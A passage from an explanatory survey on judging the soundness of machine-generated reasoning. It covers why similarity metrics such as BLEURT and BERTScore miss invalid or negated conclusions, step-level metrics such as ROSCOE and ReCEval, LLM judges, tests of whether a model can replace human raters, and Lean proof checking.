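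|---|---|---|
| First premise | RSA is a cryptographic system | RSA is a company |
| Second premise | Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely | Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely |
| System's conclusion | RSA lets people exchange messages securely | RSA lets people exchange messages securely |
| Reference | RSA lets people exchange messages securely | RSA lets people exchange messages securely |
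| BLEURT score | Same | Same |
| Valid? | Yes | No |

There is also a security company called RSA, so the new premise is true. But nothing in the second column connects a company with cryptographic systems, so the conclusion no longer follows. The general argument has four parts:

1. BLEURT calculates its score from the reference and the candidate alone.
2. Whether a conclusion is valid depends on its premises.
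3. Changing the premises can therefore make a conclusion invalid without changing its score.
4. So no cutoff score can accept every valid conclusion and reject every invalid one.

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore also compare a candidate text with a reference, so the argument applies to them too. More training would not help, because the information needed to judge the reasoning is not in the input. BLEURT did learn from an entailment classifier during pre-training, but that classifier compared a sentence with an altered copy of it, not a conclusion with its premises.

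Nobody would write this reference for the premises in the second column, because someone checks that a reference follows from its premises. That check is the evidence of validity, and it applies to a matching conclusion only if the system reasoned from the same premises.

Including the premises in both texts would change the score, but perhaps not by much. Written out in full, with "So" before the conclusion, the valid argument has 19 words and the invalid one has 18, and they share 17. The average of ROUGE-1 precision and recall is 0.92. BLEURT might penalise the wrong word more heavily, but it was trained on ratings of translations, and a translation with one wrong noun can still be mostly good.

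Systems do produce steps like the one in the second column. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) gives an example of a system that had to show that the next new moon would fall on June 30. From the premises that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that each phase returns after 28 days, it concluded that the next new moon would come 28 days after June 2. June 2 fits the answer, but it isn't in either premise. If a reference had reached the same conclusion from premises that included the date, the invalid step would have received a high score.

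The same problem arises in formal reasoning. Whether two causal formulas are equivalent can depend on a graph showing which variables affect which, but BERTScore compares only the formulas. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) lists wrong formulas that received high BERTScores. Instead of measuring similarity, it tests whether one formula can be derived from the other under the rules for that graph.

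### Small edits and different routes

A similarity metric can also fail when the premises stay the same, because one added word can reverse a conclusion and a correct paraphrase may share few words with the reference. The table compares two candidates with "RSA lets people exchange messages securely", again using ROUGE-1 averaged over both directions.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
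| RSA never lets people exchange messages securely | 0.92 | Opposite |
| With RSA, users can send each other private messages | 0.27 | Nearly the same |

BLEURT should do better than ROUGE here, since its training included paraphrases and contradictions. But comparing meanings instead of words doesn't guarantee that a metric will give a reversed claim a lower score. *MedMeta* (2026) tested this with BERTScore. Six language models wrote conclusions for medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. They worked once from the real studies and once from versions with negated findings. Average BERTScores ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 with the real studies and from 0.840 to 0.845 with the negated ones. For four of the six models, the score was slightly higher with the negated studies, though all the differences were about the size of the margins of error.

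*MedMeta* describes the conclusions that models generated from negated studies as false. Some may have been true, since a model could have drawn on its training instead of the sources. Even so, BERTScore did not reflect the change in the sources.

Numerical errors can also have little effect on similarity scores, because one wrong digit can ruin a calculation without changing much of the text. *RusFinChain* (2026), a test of financial reasoning in Russian, reports an average BERTScore of 0.671 although only 29.4% of final answers were numerically correct. These two figures are on different scales, so the gap between them proves little. The models' score of 0.65 out of 1 for matching the reference's individual steps is stronger evidence. They often reproduced the outline of a solution but got the answer wrong.

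A similarity metric can also make the opposite error and give a low score to a sound argument that reasons differently from the reference. The two good explanations of graphite's conductivity quoted earlier share few words and start from different premises. Even the same premises can support several valid conclusions. When Bostrom and colleagues sorted their model's conclusions by BLEURT score, the examples at the bottom of the range were worded very differently from the references but still combined the given facts consistently.

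### Evidence that similarity is a useful proxy

These examples show that a similarity score can be wrong, but not how often. The score could still be useful if sound explanations usually resemble the reference and unsound ones usually don't.

The best-known evidence for BLEURT comes from Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*. They asked 85 people to explain three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some events affect the probability of others. One showed how a burglary or an earthquake might set off an alarm. Another 56 people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. BLEURT and BERTScore correlated better with these ratings than BLEU and ROUGE did.

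People had written all the explanations, so the study did not test whether BLEURT can detect language models' mistakes. Raters did not judge validity either. They rated informativeness by how relevant the information was, and an explanation can be relevant, clear and wrong. Clinciu and colleagues also removed explanations on which raters were closely split between good and bad, leaving 142 of 250. This made the ratings more reliable but probably also made the metrics' task easier.

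*Chain of Explanation* (2022) found a similar pattern for explanations of why a post is hateful. BLEURT had the highest correlations of the metrics tested, but they were moderate, at 0.50 for informativeness and 0.41 for clarity, compared with 0.34 and 0.26 for BERTScore. Again, neither quality shows whether the reasoning is sound.

Bostrom and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because one of them checked by hand whether each conclusion was valid, without knowing which system had written it. They tested substitution, which replaces one term with another, as in the RSA example, and contraposition, which swaps the two parts of a rule and negates both, so that "Pesticides that contain DDT harm birds" becomes "Pesticides that don't harm birds don't contain DDT". Their method, ParaPattern, trains a language model on deductions built automatically from Wikipedia sentences, with the premises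 paraphrased for variety.

| System | BLEURT, substitution | Valid | BLEURT, contraposition | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaPattern | 0.66 | 87% | 0.69 | 80% |
| ParaPattern without paraphrases | 0.49 | 55% | 0.31 | 38% |
| BART trained on general entailments | −0.06 | 6% | −0.16 | 2% |
| GPT-2 without special training | −0.88 | 1% | −0.89 | 1% |
| BART trained on template-written proofs | −1.18 | 4% | −1.39 | 0% |

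BLEURT ranked the systems in the same order as the hand check for contraposition, and swapped only the two weakest systems for substitution. This is good evidence that BLEURT can separate systems that reason well from systems that hardly reason at all.

But the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers had written short test items, each with one obvious conclusion, so a valid answer was likely to resemble the reference. The systems also differed widely, and some of the weak ones often copied a premise. Even so, the size of a BLEURT gap was a poor guide to the difference in validity. On substitution, the two BART systems differed by 1.12 on BLEURT but only two percentage points in validity, while the two versions of ParaPattern differed by only 0.17 on BLEURT but 32 points in validity.

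To compare systems on QASC, a more varied set of facts that crowd workers had combined, the researchers checked 100 conclusions per system by hand instead of using BLEURT. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a system predicts the reference better. The BART model trained on general entailments got 3.83, better than ParaPattern's 4.82, yet only 8% of its conclusions were valid, compared with 73% of ParaPattern's. The BART model tended to repeat premises, and the references shared many words with the premises. Perplexity is not a similarity metric, but this result shows how a score based on a reference can reward copying instead of reasoning.

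### Evidence against the proxy

Metrics correlate less with human scores when there are more ways to explain the same answer. *e-ViL* (2021) compared metrics with human scores for 3,566 generated explanations of answers about images. The highest correlation for any metric on any dataset was 0.293. On the dataset with the most complex and speculative explanations, BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with the human scores.

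Metrics may also measure the wrong quality. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), three crowd workers rated explanations from 1 to 3. BLEU and BERTScore were consistent with the ratings for grammar but clearly disagreed with those for sufficiency, meaning whether an explanation shows why the answer is right. In one experiment, after a program rewrote a model's explanations of common-sense answers, the average ratings rose from 2.02 to 2.17 for sufficiency and from 1.73 to 2.59 for conciseness. BLEU fell from 3.15 to 2.78 out of 100, and BERTScore rose only from 84.4 to 85.0.

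The study by Clinciu and colleagues led Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) to ask whether BLEURT could replace human raters altogether. Their paper, *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, tested seven models that read two sentences, decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explain their decision. The researchers used 100 pairs of sentences, half of which needed a lot of outside knowledge. As an eighth condition, they included the labels and explanations that people had written for the dataset, which also served as the references.

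Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each label was correct and whether each explanation was correct, grammatical and included the necessary common sense. The researchers planned five ratings per item, which would give 500 ratings per condition on each question and 4,000 in total. They collected responses from 290 workers and discarded the 31% that took less than five minutes. Their statistical model allowed for lenient workers and difficult items.

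The models' BLEU scores differed by up to 10.17 points and their BLEURT scores by up to 0.31, from −0.822 to −0.511. The models furthest apart on either metric did not differ significantly on any of the four questions. For explanation correctness, only two pairs of conditions differed significantly. An ensemble, a combination of several models, had a BLEURT score of −0.577 and differed from two models that scored −0.820 and −0.809, but the model with the highest BLEURT score did not differ significantly from any other.

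The study had too few ratings to detect small differences between models. If about 70% of ratings were favourable and every rating was independent, 500 ratings per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about eight percentage points. The researchers also corrected for many comparisons, which makes smaller gaps even harder to detect. The study therefore shows that a large BLEURT gap need not mean a large difference in what raters think, but it can't rule out a modest difference.

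The human-written references did no better than the models. They ranked in the lower half on all four questions, and their labels were the least likely to be rated correct, though not significantly so. If the references are no better than the texts being tested, similarity to them does not show quality. For example, one reference was meant to explain why a man playing the accordion while happy people pass by is not a mime with angry people glaring at him. It mostly restated the two sentences with "either" and "or" between them. One model's explanation, "Happy people are not angry people", is shorter and gives a reason.

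The raters may also be at fault. Untrained workers often overlook errors of content, as the experiments with teachers and planted mistakes showed, and nobody in this study checked the logic independently. The study's results are strong evidence against using BLEURT to predict crowd ratings, but weaker evidence that BLEURT fails to track validity.

### A cutoff for proof trees

Researchers have used BLEURT to mark reasoning as right or wrong on EntailmentBank, a dataset of 1,840 proofs for school science questions (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021, *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*). Each proof is a tree in which known facts combine to give intermediate conclusions, which combine with other facts until they reach the answer. Trained annotators wrote the proofs, and a second annotator reviewed every step. The standard was what a person would typically infer, which is looser than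 strict logical validity.

In the easiest version of the task, a model receives the answer and exactly the facts used in the reference tree, and must arrange them into a proof. The scoring program checks three things:

- **Facts:** Every fact has a label, so the program can compare the labels in the two trees.
- **Steps:** For each step, the program checks whether the model combined the same facts and earlier conclusions as the reference did.
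- **Intermediate conclusions:** The model writes these in its own words, so the program compares each one with its counterpart in the reference. A conclusion counts as correct if its BLEURT score is above 0.28.

A tree is fully correct only if it passes all three checks. BLEURT affects only the third.

Dalvi and colleagues chose the cutoff using some of 300 sentence pairs that they had labeled by hand. They report a correlation of 0.67 between BLEURT and the human scores. They also report a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80, which means that BLEURT passed 88% of the correct conclusions and 20% of the wrong ones.

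How much this matters depends on how good the system is. The table shows what these error rates imply for systems of different quality.

| Conclusions that are correct | Conclusions that pass | Passing conclusions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 98% |
| 70% | 68% | 91% |
| 50% | 54% | 81% |
| 30% | 40% | 65% |
| 10% | 27% | 33% |

For a strong system, a pass is good evidence that a conclusion is correct. For the weakest system in the table, two thirds of the passes are mistakes. The cutoff also makes systems look more alike. A true gap of 20 points, between 70% and 50%, shrinks to about 14. If the error rates are the same for both systems, researchers can correct for this:

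$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\text{share passing} - 0.20}{0.68}$$

Here 0.20 is the share of wrong conclusions that pass, and 0.68 is the difference between the two pass rates, 0.88 − 0.20. If 40% of a system's conclusions pass, about 29% of all its conclusions are correct. But the error rates are estimates from at most 300 pairs, and a different system may make mistakes that are harder to detect.

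Errors also add up across a tree. If BLEURT's errors are independent, a correct tree with two intermediate conclusions has a 23% chance of failing because BLEURT rejects at least one of them.

Dalvi and colleagues then judged 50 randomly chosen trees themselves and accepted 58%, while about 35% of the model's trees passed the automatic scoring. With only 50 trees, the 95% confidence interval for the human figure is roughly 44% to 72%, but even the low end is well above 35%.

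This gap arose most often because the same facts can form more than one valid tree, rather than because of BLEURT. For example, the reference might combine three facts in a single step, while a model combines two of them first and then adds the third. Both proofs are valid, but the model gets full marks for its facts and zero for its steps. Even a perfect measure of sentence similarity would not change that zero, because the program checks steps by their labels.

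The two faults can have opposite effects on the score. The structure check lowers it by rejecting valid trees, while BLEURT can lower it by rejecting correct conclusions or raise it by passing wrong ones. The correct answer to a question about whether someone can be seen in a dark room was no, but one invalid tree included the conclusion "the person outside can see the person in the dark room". This conclusion differs from a correct one mainly by a "not", and a similarity metric may miss such a difference.

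Invalid steps often rely on missing premises. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from imperfect trees and found that 30% were correct and 13% were nearly correct. In 47% of the failures, the conclusion did not follow from the step's premises because the model had used information from elsewhere in its input. In another 41%, the conclusion only repeated a premise.

Yang and colleagues kept the 0.28 cutoff for their own system, with the same version of BLEURT, but warned that the scores do not account for cases with several valid trees. They also checked 100 steps from each of three systems by hand. Adding a search for better proofs, guided by a program that checks each step against its premises, raised the share of valid steps from 65% to 77%. In the automatic evaluation, the share of fully correct trees rose only from 31.8% to 33.3%. With 100 steps per system, chance could just about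 explain the difference in the hand-checked steps.

### When a similarity score is usable evidence

Researchers can use similarity to measure validity only if they restrict the task and the scoring, as EntailmentBank does. In its easiest task, the model receives only the facts in the reference tree. In the hardest, the model must search a large collection of facts, from which Dalvi and colleagues removed sentences similar to those in the reference to make finding another valid proof less likely. The scoring program also checks that a step uses the same premises as the reference step. If it does, and the reference step is valid, a conclusion with the same meaning must also be valid. BLEURT is then used only to determine whether two sentences mean the same thing, and researchers can measure how often its result is correct.

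An open-ended explanation meets none of these conditions. The system supplies its own premises, some of which may be false, and there may be many good explanations. The score then shows how closely the explanation resembles the reference, which is not enough to call the reasoning sound or unsound.

Similarity scores are still common in recent work on reasoning, usually alongside a model judge. *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025) uses ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore to compare explanations of fact-checking verdicts with reference explanations, then uses language models to rate qualities such as logicality and accuracy. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) uses BLEU and BLEURT for generated text, but uses a language model to check whether conclusions contradict their premises. That check correctly compares the conclusion with its premises, but a conclusion can be consistent with its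 premises without following from them. For example, "RSA lets people exchange messages securely" doesn't contradict "RSA is a company", but it doesn't follow from it either.

An evaluation can still depend on the reference after a judge is added. *CURV* (2026), a study of how models reason about charts, averages five similarity measures, including ROUGE-L and BERTScore, into a score for reasoning. It also has GPT-4.1-mini rate the reasoning from 0 to 10, but one of the judge's three criteria is how well the reasoning matches the reference. A sound argument that differs from the reference could therefore lose marks on both scores. Metrics such as ROSCOE and ReCEval instead examine the steps of an argument, which is closer to testing whether it is sound.

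For the graphite study, BLEURT could help the group compare versions of its system during development, if each version gets the same questions and premises and the expert's references are sound. The group should also check a random sample by hand from above and below any cutoff, because checking only low-scoring outputs would miss errors that resemble the reference. It would also need to choose its own cutoff instead of reusing 0.28.

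The group can run a quick test before relying on the score. It could take 50 sound explanations worded differently from the references and make a flawed copy of each by adding a "not", changing a number or replacing a premise with a false one. If many of the flawed copies score above the cutoff, or higher than other sound explanations, the metric is unsuitable for judging soundness on those questions. Good results would be encouraging, but only for the kinds of error the group planted.

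## Checking reasoning step by step

To decide whether an explanation is sound, a checker has to trace each conclusion back to its premises. Some premises come from the question, some are conclusions of earlier steps, and others are facts the writer has assumed. The checker needs to know whether each conclusion follows from its premises, whether the writer has reported the question correctly, and whether the assumed facts are true. In the graphite explanation, the checker can find the mistake only by checking the assumed facts.

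Checking the final answer is not enough. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, describe a group of AI agents that correctly answered a question with the name Bill McCutcheon. Before that, one agent had asked another whether McCutcheon was an actor. The second agent wrote "software engineer" in its reasoning but replied "yes". A score based only on the final answer would count the group's work as a success.

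### Nine kinds of error

In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) read reasoning that language models had written and sorted its faults into nine types. They then built 18 automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning.

| Error type | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Factuality | A detail doesn't match the problem |
| Hallucination | The explanation adds wrong or irrelevant information that the problem doesn't contain |
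| Commonsense | The model lacks general knowledge, such as "all ducks are birds" |
| Missing step | The explanation leaves out something needed to reach the answer |
| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or don't fit together |
| Arithmetic | A calculation is wrong |
| Redundancy | The explanation includes information that the answer doesn't need |
| Repetition | A step restates an earlier one |
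| Grammar | The grammar is faulty or unconventional |

Redundancy, repetition and bad grammar make an explanation worse to read but not unsound. "Factuality" here means agreement with the problem as stated, so an explanation with no factuality errors can still be false.

Many of the ROSCOE scores measure how similar each step is to the text of the problem, so they don't need a reference. A step that resembles nothing in the problem gets a low score, since it may be irrelevant or invented.

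Two other scores use an entailment model, like the one that BLEURT learned from in training, to estimate the probability that two texts contradict each other. One score looks for contradictions between steps, and the other for contradictions between a step and the problem. For steps $h_i$ and $h_j$, the first score is

$$1 - \max_{j<i}\; p_{\text{contradiction}}(h_i, h_j)$$

If the worst pair of steps has a 90% probability of being contradictory, the explanation scores 0.1, however good the other steps are.

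Comparing statements in pairs can miss a contradiction that involves three of them. "All metals conduct electricity", "graphite is a metal" and "graphite does not conduct electricity" cannot all be true, but any two of them can be true together. An unsupported conclusion can also score well if it contradicts nothing.

### Comparing the scores with experts' marks

To test the scores, Golovneva and colleagues had five expert annotators mark errors in reasoning by GPT-3 and another model. They chose experts over crowd workers because the task was mentally demanding and required detailed marking. This was sensible, because untrained workers often miss content errors.

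They compared the scores with the experts' marks using Somers' D, a rank correlation that suits yes-or-no labels. Among all pairs of explanations in which only one has a given error, Somers' D is the share in which the metric scores the error-free explanation higher, minus the share in which it scores the flawed one higher. It is 1 if the error-free explanation always scores higher, 0 if the metric does no better than chance, and −1 if the flawed one always scores higher.

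| Source of the problems | BLEURT | Best ROSCOE score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.256 | 0.638 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 0.328 | 0.824 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.541 | 0.799 |
| COSMOS-QA (common sense) | 0.218 | 0.658 |
| SemEval 2018 (common sense) | −0.356 | 0.535 |

If there are no ties, a value of 0.256 means that BLEURT scored the error-free explanation higher in about 63% of pairs, compared with 82% for ROSCOE's 0.638. On SemEval, BLEURT scored the flawed explanation higher in about 68% of pairs.

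These figures overstate how well the metrics work. Each is the highest result across the error types, excluding results that were not statistically significant. A metric that detects repetition well could therefore get a high figure even if it misses bad logic. The ROSCOE column also takes the best of several scores, some of them calculated with three different language models, so ROSCOE had many more chances than BLEURT to get a high figure by luck.

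BLEURT was also at a disadvantage because Golovneva and colleagues gave it the problem text instead of a reference. The comparison shows that BLEURT evaluates reasoning poorly without a reference, but not how well it would have done with one.

ROSCOE scores also have no single cutoff that works for every dataset. When the researchers planted repeated steps in reasoning from several datasets, a cutoff of about 0.95 on one score worked well for EntailmentBank. On another dataset, the same cutoff would have flagged almost every explanation, including those with no planted error.

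### Testing whether a conclusion follows

*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a reasoning step's premises support its conclusion. In one example, a system was asked what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth. It gave the right answer, Earth's gravity, but in one step it concluded that the Moon is a planet from the premises that the Moon is a moon and Earth is a planet.

ReCEval splits each step into separate claims and labels each one as a premise or the conclusion. An entailment model then estimates the probability that the premises imply the conclusion. This probability should be low when the premises neither support nor contradict the conclusion, so ReCEval should give a low score to the step from "RSA is a company" to "RSA lets people exchange messages securely", which BLEURT could not distinguish from the valid version.

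A second check tests whether each conclusion contradicts the problem or any earlier conclusion. On each check, the explanation gets the score of its worst step.

ReCEval also measures how informative each step is by comparing a language model's probability for the final answer before and after the step. If the step raises that probability from 20% to 40%, the gain is log₂(0.4/0.2), or 1 bit. A step that repeats an earlier one should add almost nothing. But the score measures progress towards the system's answer, which may be wrong, and a false step can score highly. For example, the false step "Graphite is a metal" makes it easier to predict the answer that graphite conducts electricity.

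The table shows Somers' D for errors that the researchers inserted into EntailmentBank proofs and for experts' marks on models' solutions to GSM8K problems. BERTScore compared the reasoning with the problem text. The last two columns give the best result from each set of scores.

| What the metric had to detect | BERTScore | ROSCOE | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted negations | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
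| Inserted hallucinations | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Experts' marks: overall quality | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Experts' marks: errors in logical deduction | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Experts' marks: arithmetic errors | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

An inserted "not" had almost no effect on how BERTScore ranked the proofs. ReCEval scored the unaltered proof higher in about 94% of pairs, but when experts had marked real errors in deduction, it scored the better solution higher in only about 62%. Inserted errors are probably easier to detect because each proof contains only one, while a model's own solution can contain several plausible mistakes. The results for real errors are a better guide to how the metrics would perform in practice.

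Even a weak metric can help in choosing among a model's answers. Prasad and colleagues had a language model write 20 solutions to each GSM8K problem and used ReCEval to pick one. Accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 19.0% when they used the best set of ROSCOE scores instead and 17.3% when the model wrote only one solution.

ReCEval would probably pass the graphite explanation, because its conclusion follows from its premises. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that the facts needed to check a step are in the problem or in earlier steps. Adding a note that graphite is not a metal might not help, since ReCEval checks only conclusions for contradictions and the false statement is a premise. ROSCOE compares whole steps with the problem text, so it would have a better chance of detecting the error.

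### Language models as judges

A model judge may correctly mark "Graphite is a metal" as false without being given the answer. It can answer the same questions as a human rater, such as "Is this premise true?" and "Does this conclusion follow?". These are large advantages over earlier metrics, and model judges are now the usual substitute for human raters.

Researchers test judges on reasoning by having them find the wrong steps. In ProcessBench, a 2025 test with 3,400 cases, a judge must find the earliest error in each mathematical solution. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to questions about recordings. It contains 3,872 pieces of reasoning by six models, divided into 23,497 steps, and a judge must find every wrong step.

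Researchers need a rule for judging steps that come after a mistake. If step 2 wrongly states that a dog is barking and step 5 uses this as a fact, Zhao and colleagues count both steps as wrong. But they don't penalise a later step that is valid in its immediate context just because an earlier step was wrong. Without such a rule, two careful people who agree on where the reasoning failed could still count different numbers of wrong steps.

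By this standard, 41% of the steps were wrong, and the first error usually came at step 2 or 3. Only 9% of the wrong steps were errors of reasoning. About three quarters were mistakes about the recording, such as sounds that weren't there or misheard words. On this kind of question, a judge that checked only the logic would miss most of the errors.

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 judges. How well a model answered the questions did not fully predict how well it judged other models' reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, clearly ahead of the best open models. However, another Gemini model had helped to label the steps. People reviewed every case where the two labeling models disagreed, but only 200 of those where they agreed. If Gemini models tend to make the same mistakes, this could have raised Gemini 3 Flash's score.

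Zhao and colleagues found that models may be biased when they judge their own reasoning. Model judges can also favour longer answers, or whichever of two answers they read first. Researchers can test for order effects by showing each pair in both orders and counting a preference only if it stays the same. They can use a judge from a different model family to avoid self-preference.

Using two judges doesn't remove mistakes that both of them make. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues report that two models labeling the steps of the same six agent runs agreed on 91% of their answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. But there were only 22 answers, so the 95% confidence interval for kappa is wide, roughly 0.58 to 1.

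Grading a whole proof is harder than judging one step, because a proof is valid only if every step is. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps and misses 20% of invalid ones, with independent errors. It would pass a valid 20-step proof 36% of the time, and one with a single invalid step about 8% of the time. If the tenth step were the first invalid one, the judge would correctly identify it as the first error about 50% of the time, because it would have to accept all nine earlier steps and then reject the tenth. Accuracy on single steps can therefore greatly overstate how well a judge grades long proofs.

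### Judging research proposals

Some judgments can't be broken down into steps that are right or wrong. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and that involved a gap of at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

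The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimated 77% for people by comparing each label with scores from the two researchers in the other discussion pair, often using a different person's score for each proposal. Another researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of the 92 pairs, and agreement on those was 83%.

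With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the other models scored within the range expected by chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Advances in other abilities have therefore not clearly improved results on this test.

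The labels are preferences, and nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeeded, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right. The 77% figure also applies only to strong, clear-cut preferences. Before discussion and filtering, estimated agreement between researchers was 53%.

### Testing whether a model can replace raters

Researchers often justify a model judge by reporting how often it matches the majority vote. This is hard to interpret because individual people don't always match the majority either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with the people it would replace. Their test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items, and it works as follows:

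1. Leave out one person. On each item, calculate how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out.
2. Count the share of items on which the model did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a small allowance, which reflects the model's lower cost.
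4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one version of the instructions. This shows that a suitable model often exists, though any particular model may still fail.

Each person must label enough items to be compared with the model separately. Crowdsourced studies often don't meet this condition because workers choose how many items to rate. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed a test that doesn't depend on who gave each label.

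Omar and colleagues draw a random sample of items and take three human labels for each. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replace one label per item with the model's, and calculate alpha again. They repeat this 300 times with new samples. The model passes if replacing a label lowers alpha by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the samples.

The margin is 10% of the human disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha. If alpha is 0.60 for the human labels, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so alpha must stay above 0.56 when the model's labels are included.

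In simulations with 100 items, 88% of models that were more accurate than the human raters passed the test, while fewer than 5% of less accurate models did. The test needs more items when questions have only two possible labels. A model that answers at random can pass when agreement among the human raters is very low (alpha below 0.1), so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

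They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets, although not every model could handle every type of data. With the standard instructions, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best of up to five sets of instructions for each combination, this rose to 95, or 47%. The second figure is probably too high, because trying several sets of instructions gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on one dataset of restaurant reviews and none passing on four others.

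One dataset, of small photographs, had correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when most people are right, as they are about photographs of cats and trucks.

When most raters are wrong, both tests favour a model that makes the same mistake. Suppose a model correctly rejects the graphite explanation, which four of the five raters accepted. If one of those four is left out, that person agrees with three of the remaining four raters, while the model agrees with only one and so loses the comparison because its answer is correct.

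The graphite group should therefore test a model judge on explanations with known faults and report its accuracy separately for false premises, invalid steps and sound explanations. If the judge catches 90 of 100 false premises, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 83% to 94%. The replacement tests are more useful for qualities without a right answer, such as whether an explanation is easy to follow.

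### Computer-checked proof

If someone can write an argument in a formal language, a computer can settle whether it is valid. Lean is a programming language for this purpose. Its checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter whether the proof is well written or who wrote it. In Lean, the graphite argument could look like this:

```
example (Thing : Type) (Metal Conducts : Thing → Prop)
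    (graphite : Thing)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Metal x → Conducts x)
    (h2 : Metal graphite) :
    Conducts graphite :=
  h1 graphite h2
```

The premise `h1` states that every metal conducts electricity, and `h2` states that graphite is a metal. The next line is the conclusion, that graphite conducts electricity. The last line proves it by applying `h1` to graphite, using `h2` as the evidence that graphite is a metal. Lean accepts this proof. If someone swapped `h2` and the conclusion, to argue that graphite is a metal because it conducts electricity, Lean would reject the proof.

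The accepted proof is valid but unsound, since `h2` is false. Lean treats "Metal" only as a name, and the proof would work equally well if every word in it were replaced with another. Someone who knows chemistry still has to check the premises. This is less of a problem in pure mathematics, where the premises are usually accepted axioms and earlier theorems that Lean has also checked.

People must also confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and dividing a number by zero also gives 0. Someone who doesn't know these conventions could misread a theorem about subtraction or division. A mistake in the assumptions can be worse, because if they contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

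Translating ordinary explanations into a formal language is often the hardest part. Prasad and colleagues mention two datasets, FOLIO and PrOntoQA, that use a fixed grammar to turn sentences into symbols automatically. Most explanations follow no such grammar, so a person or a language model has to choose the translation, and Lean can't check that choice. One way to test the translation is to have someone who hasn't seen the original explain the formal statement in plain words, then compare that explanation with the original claim.
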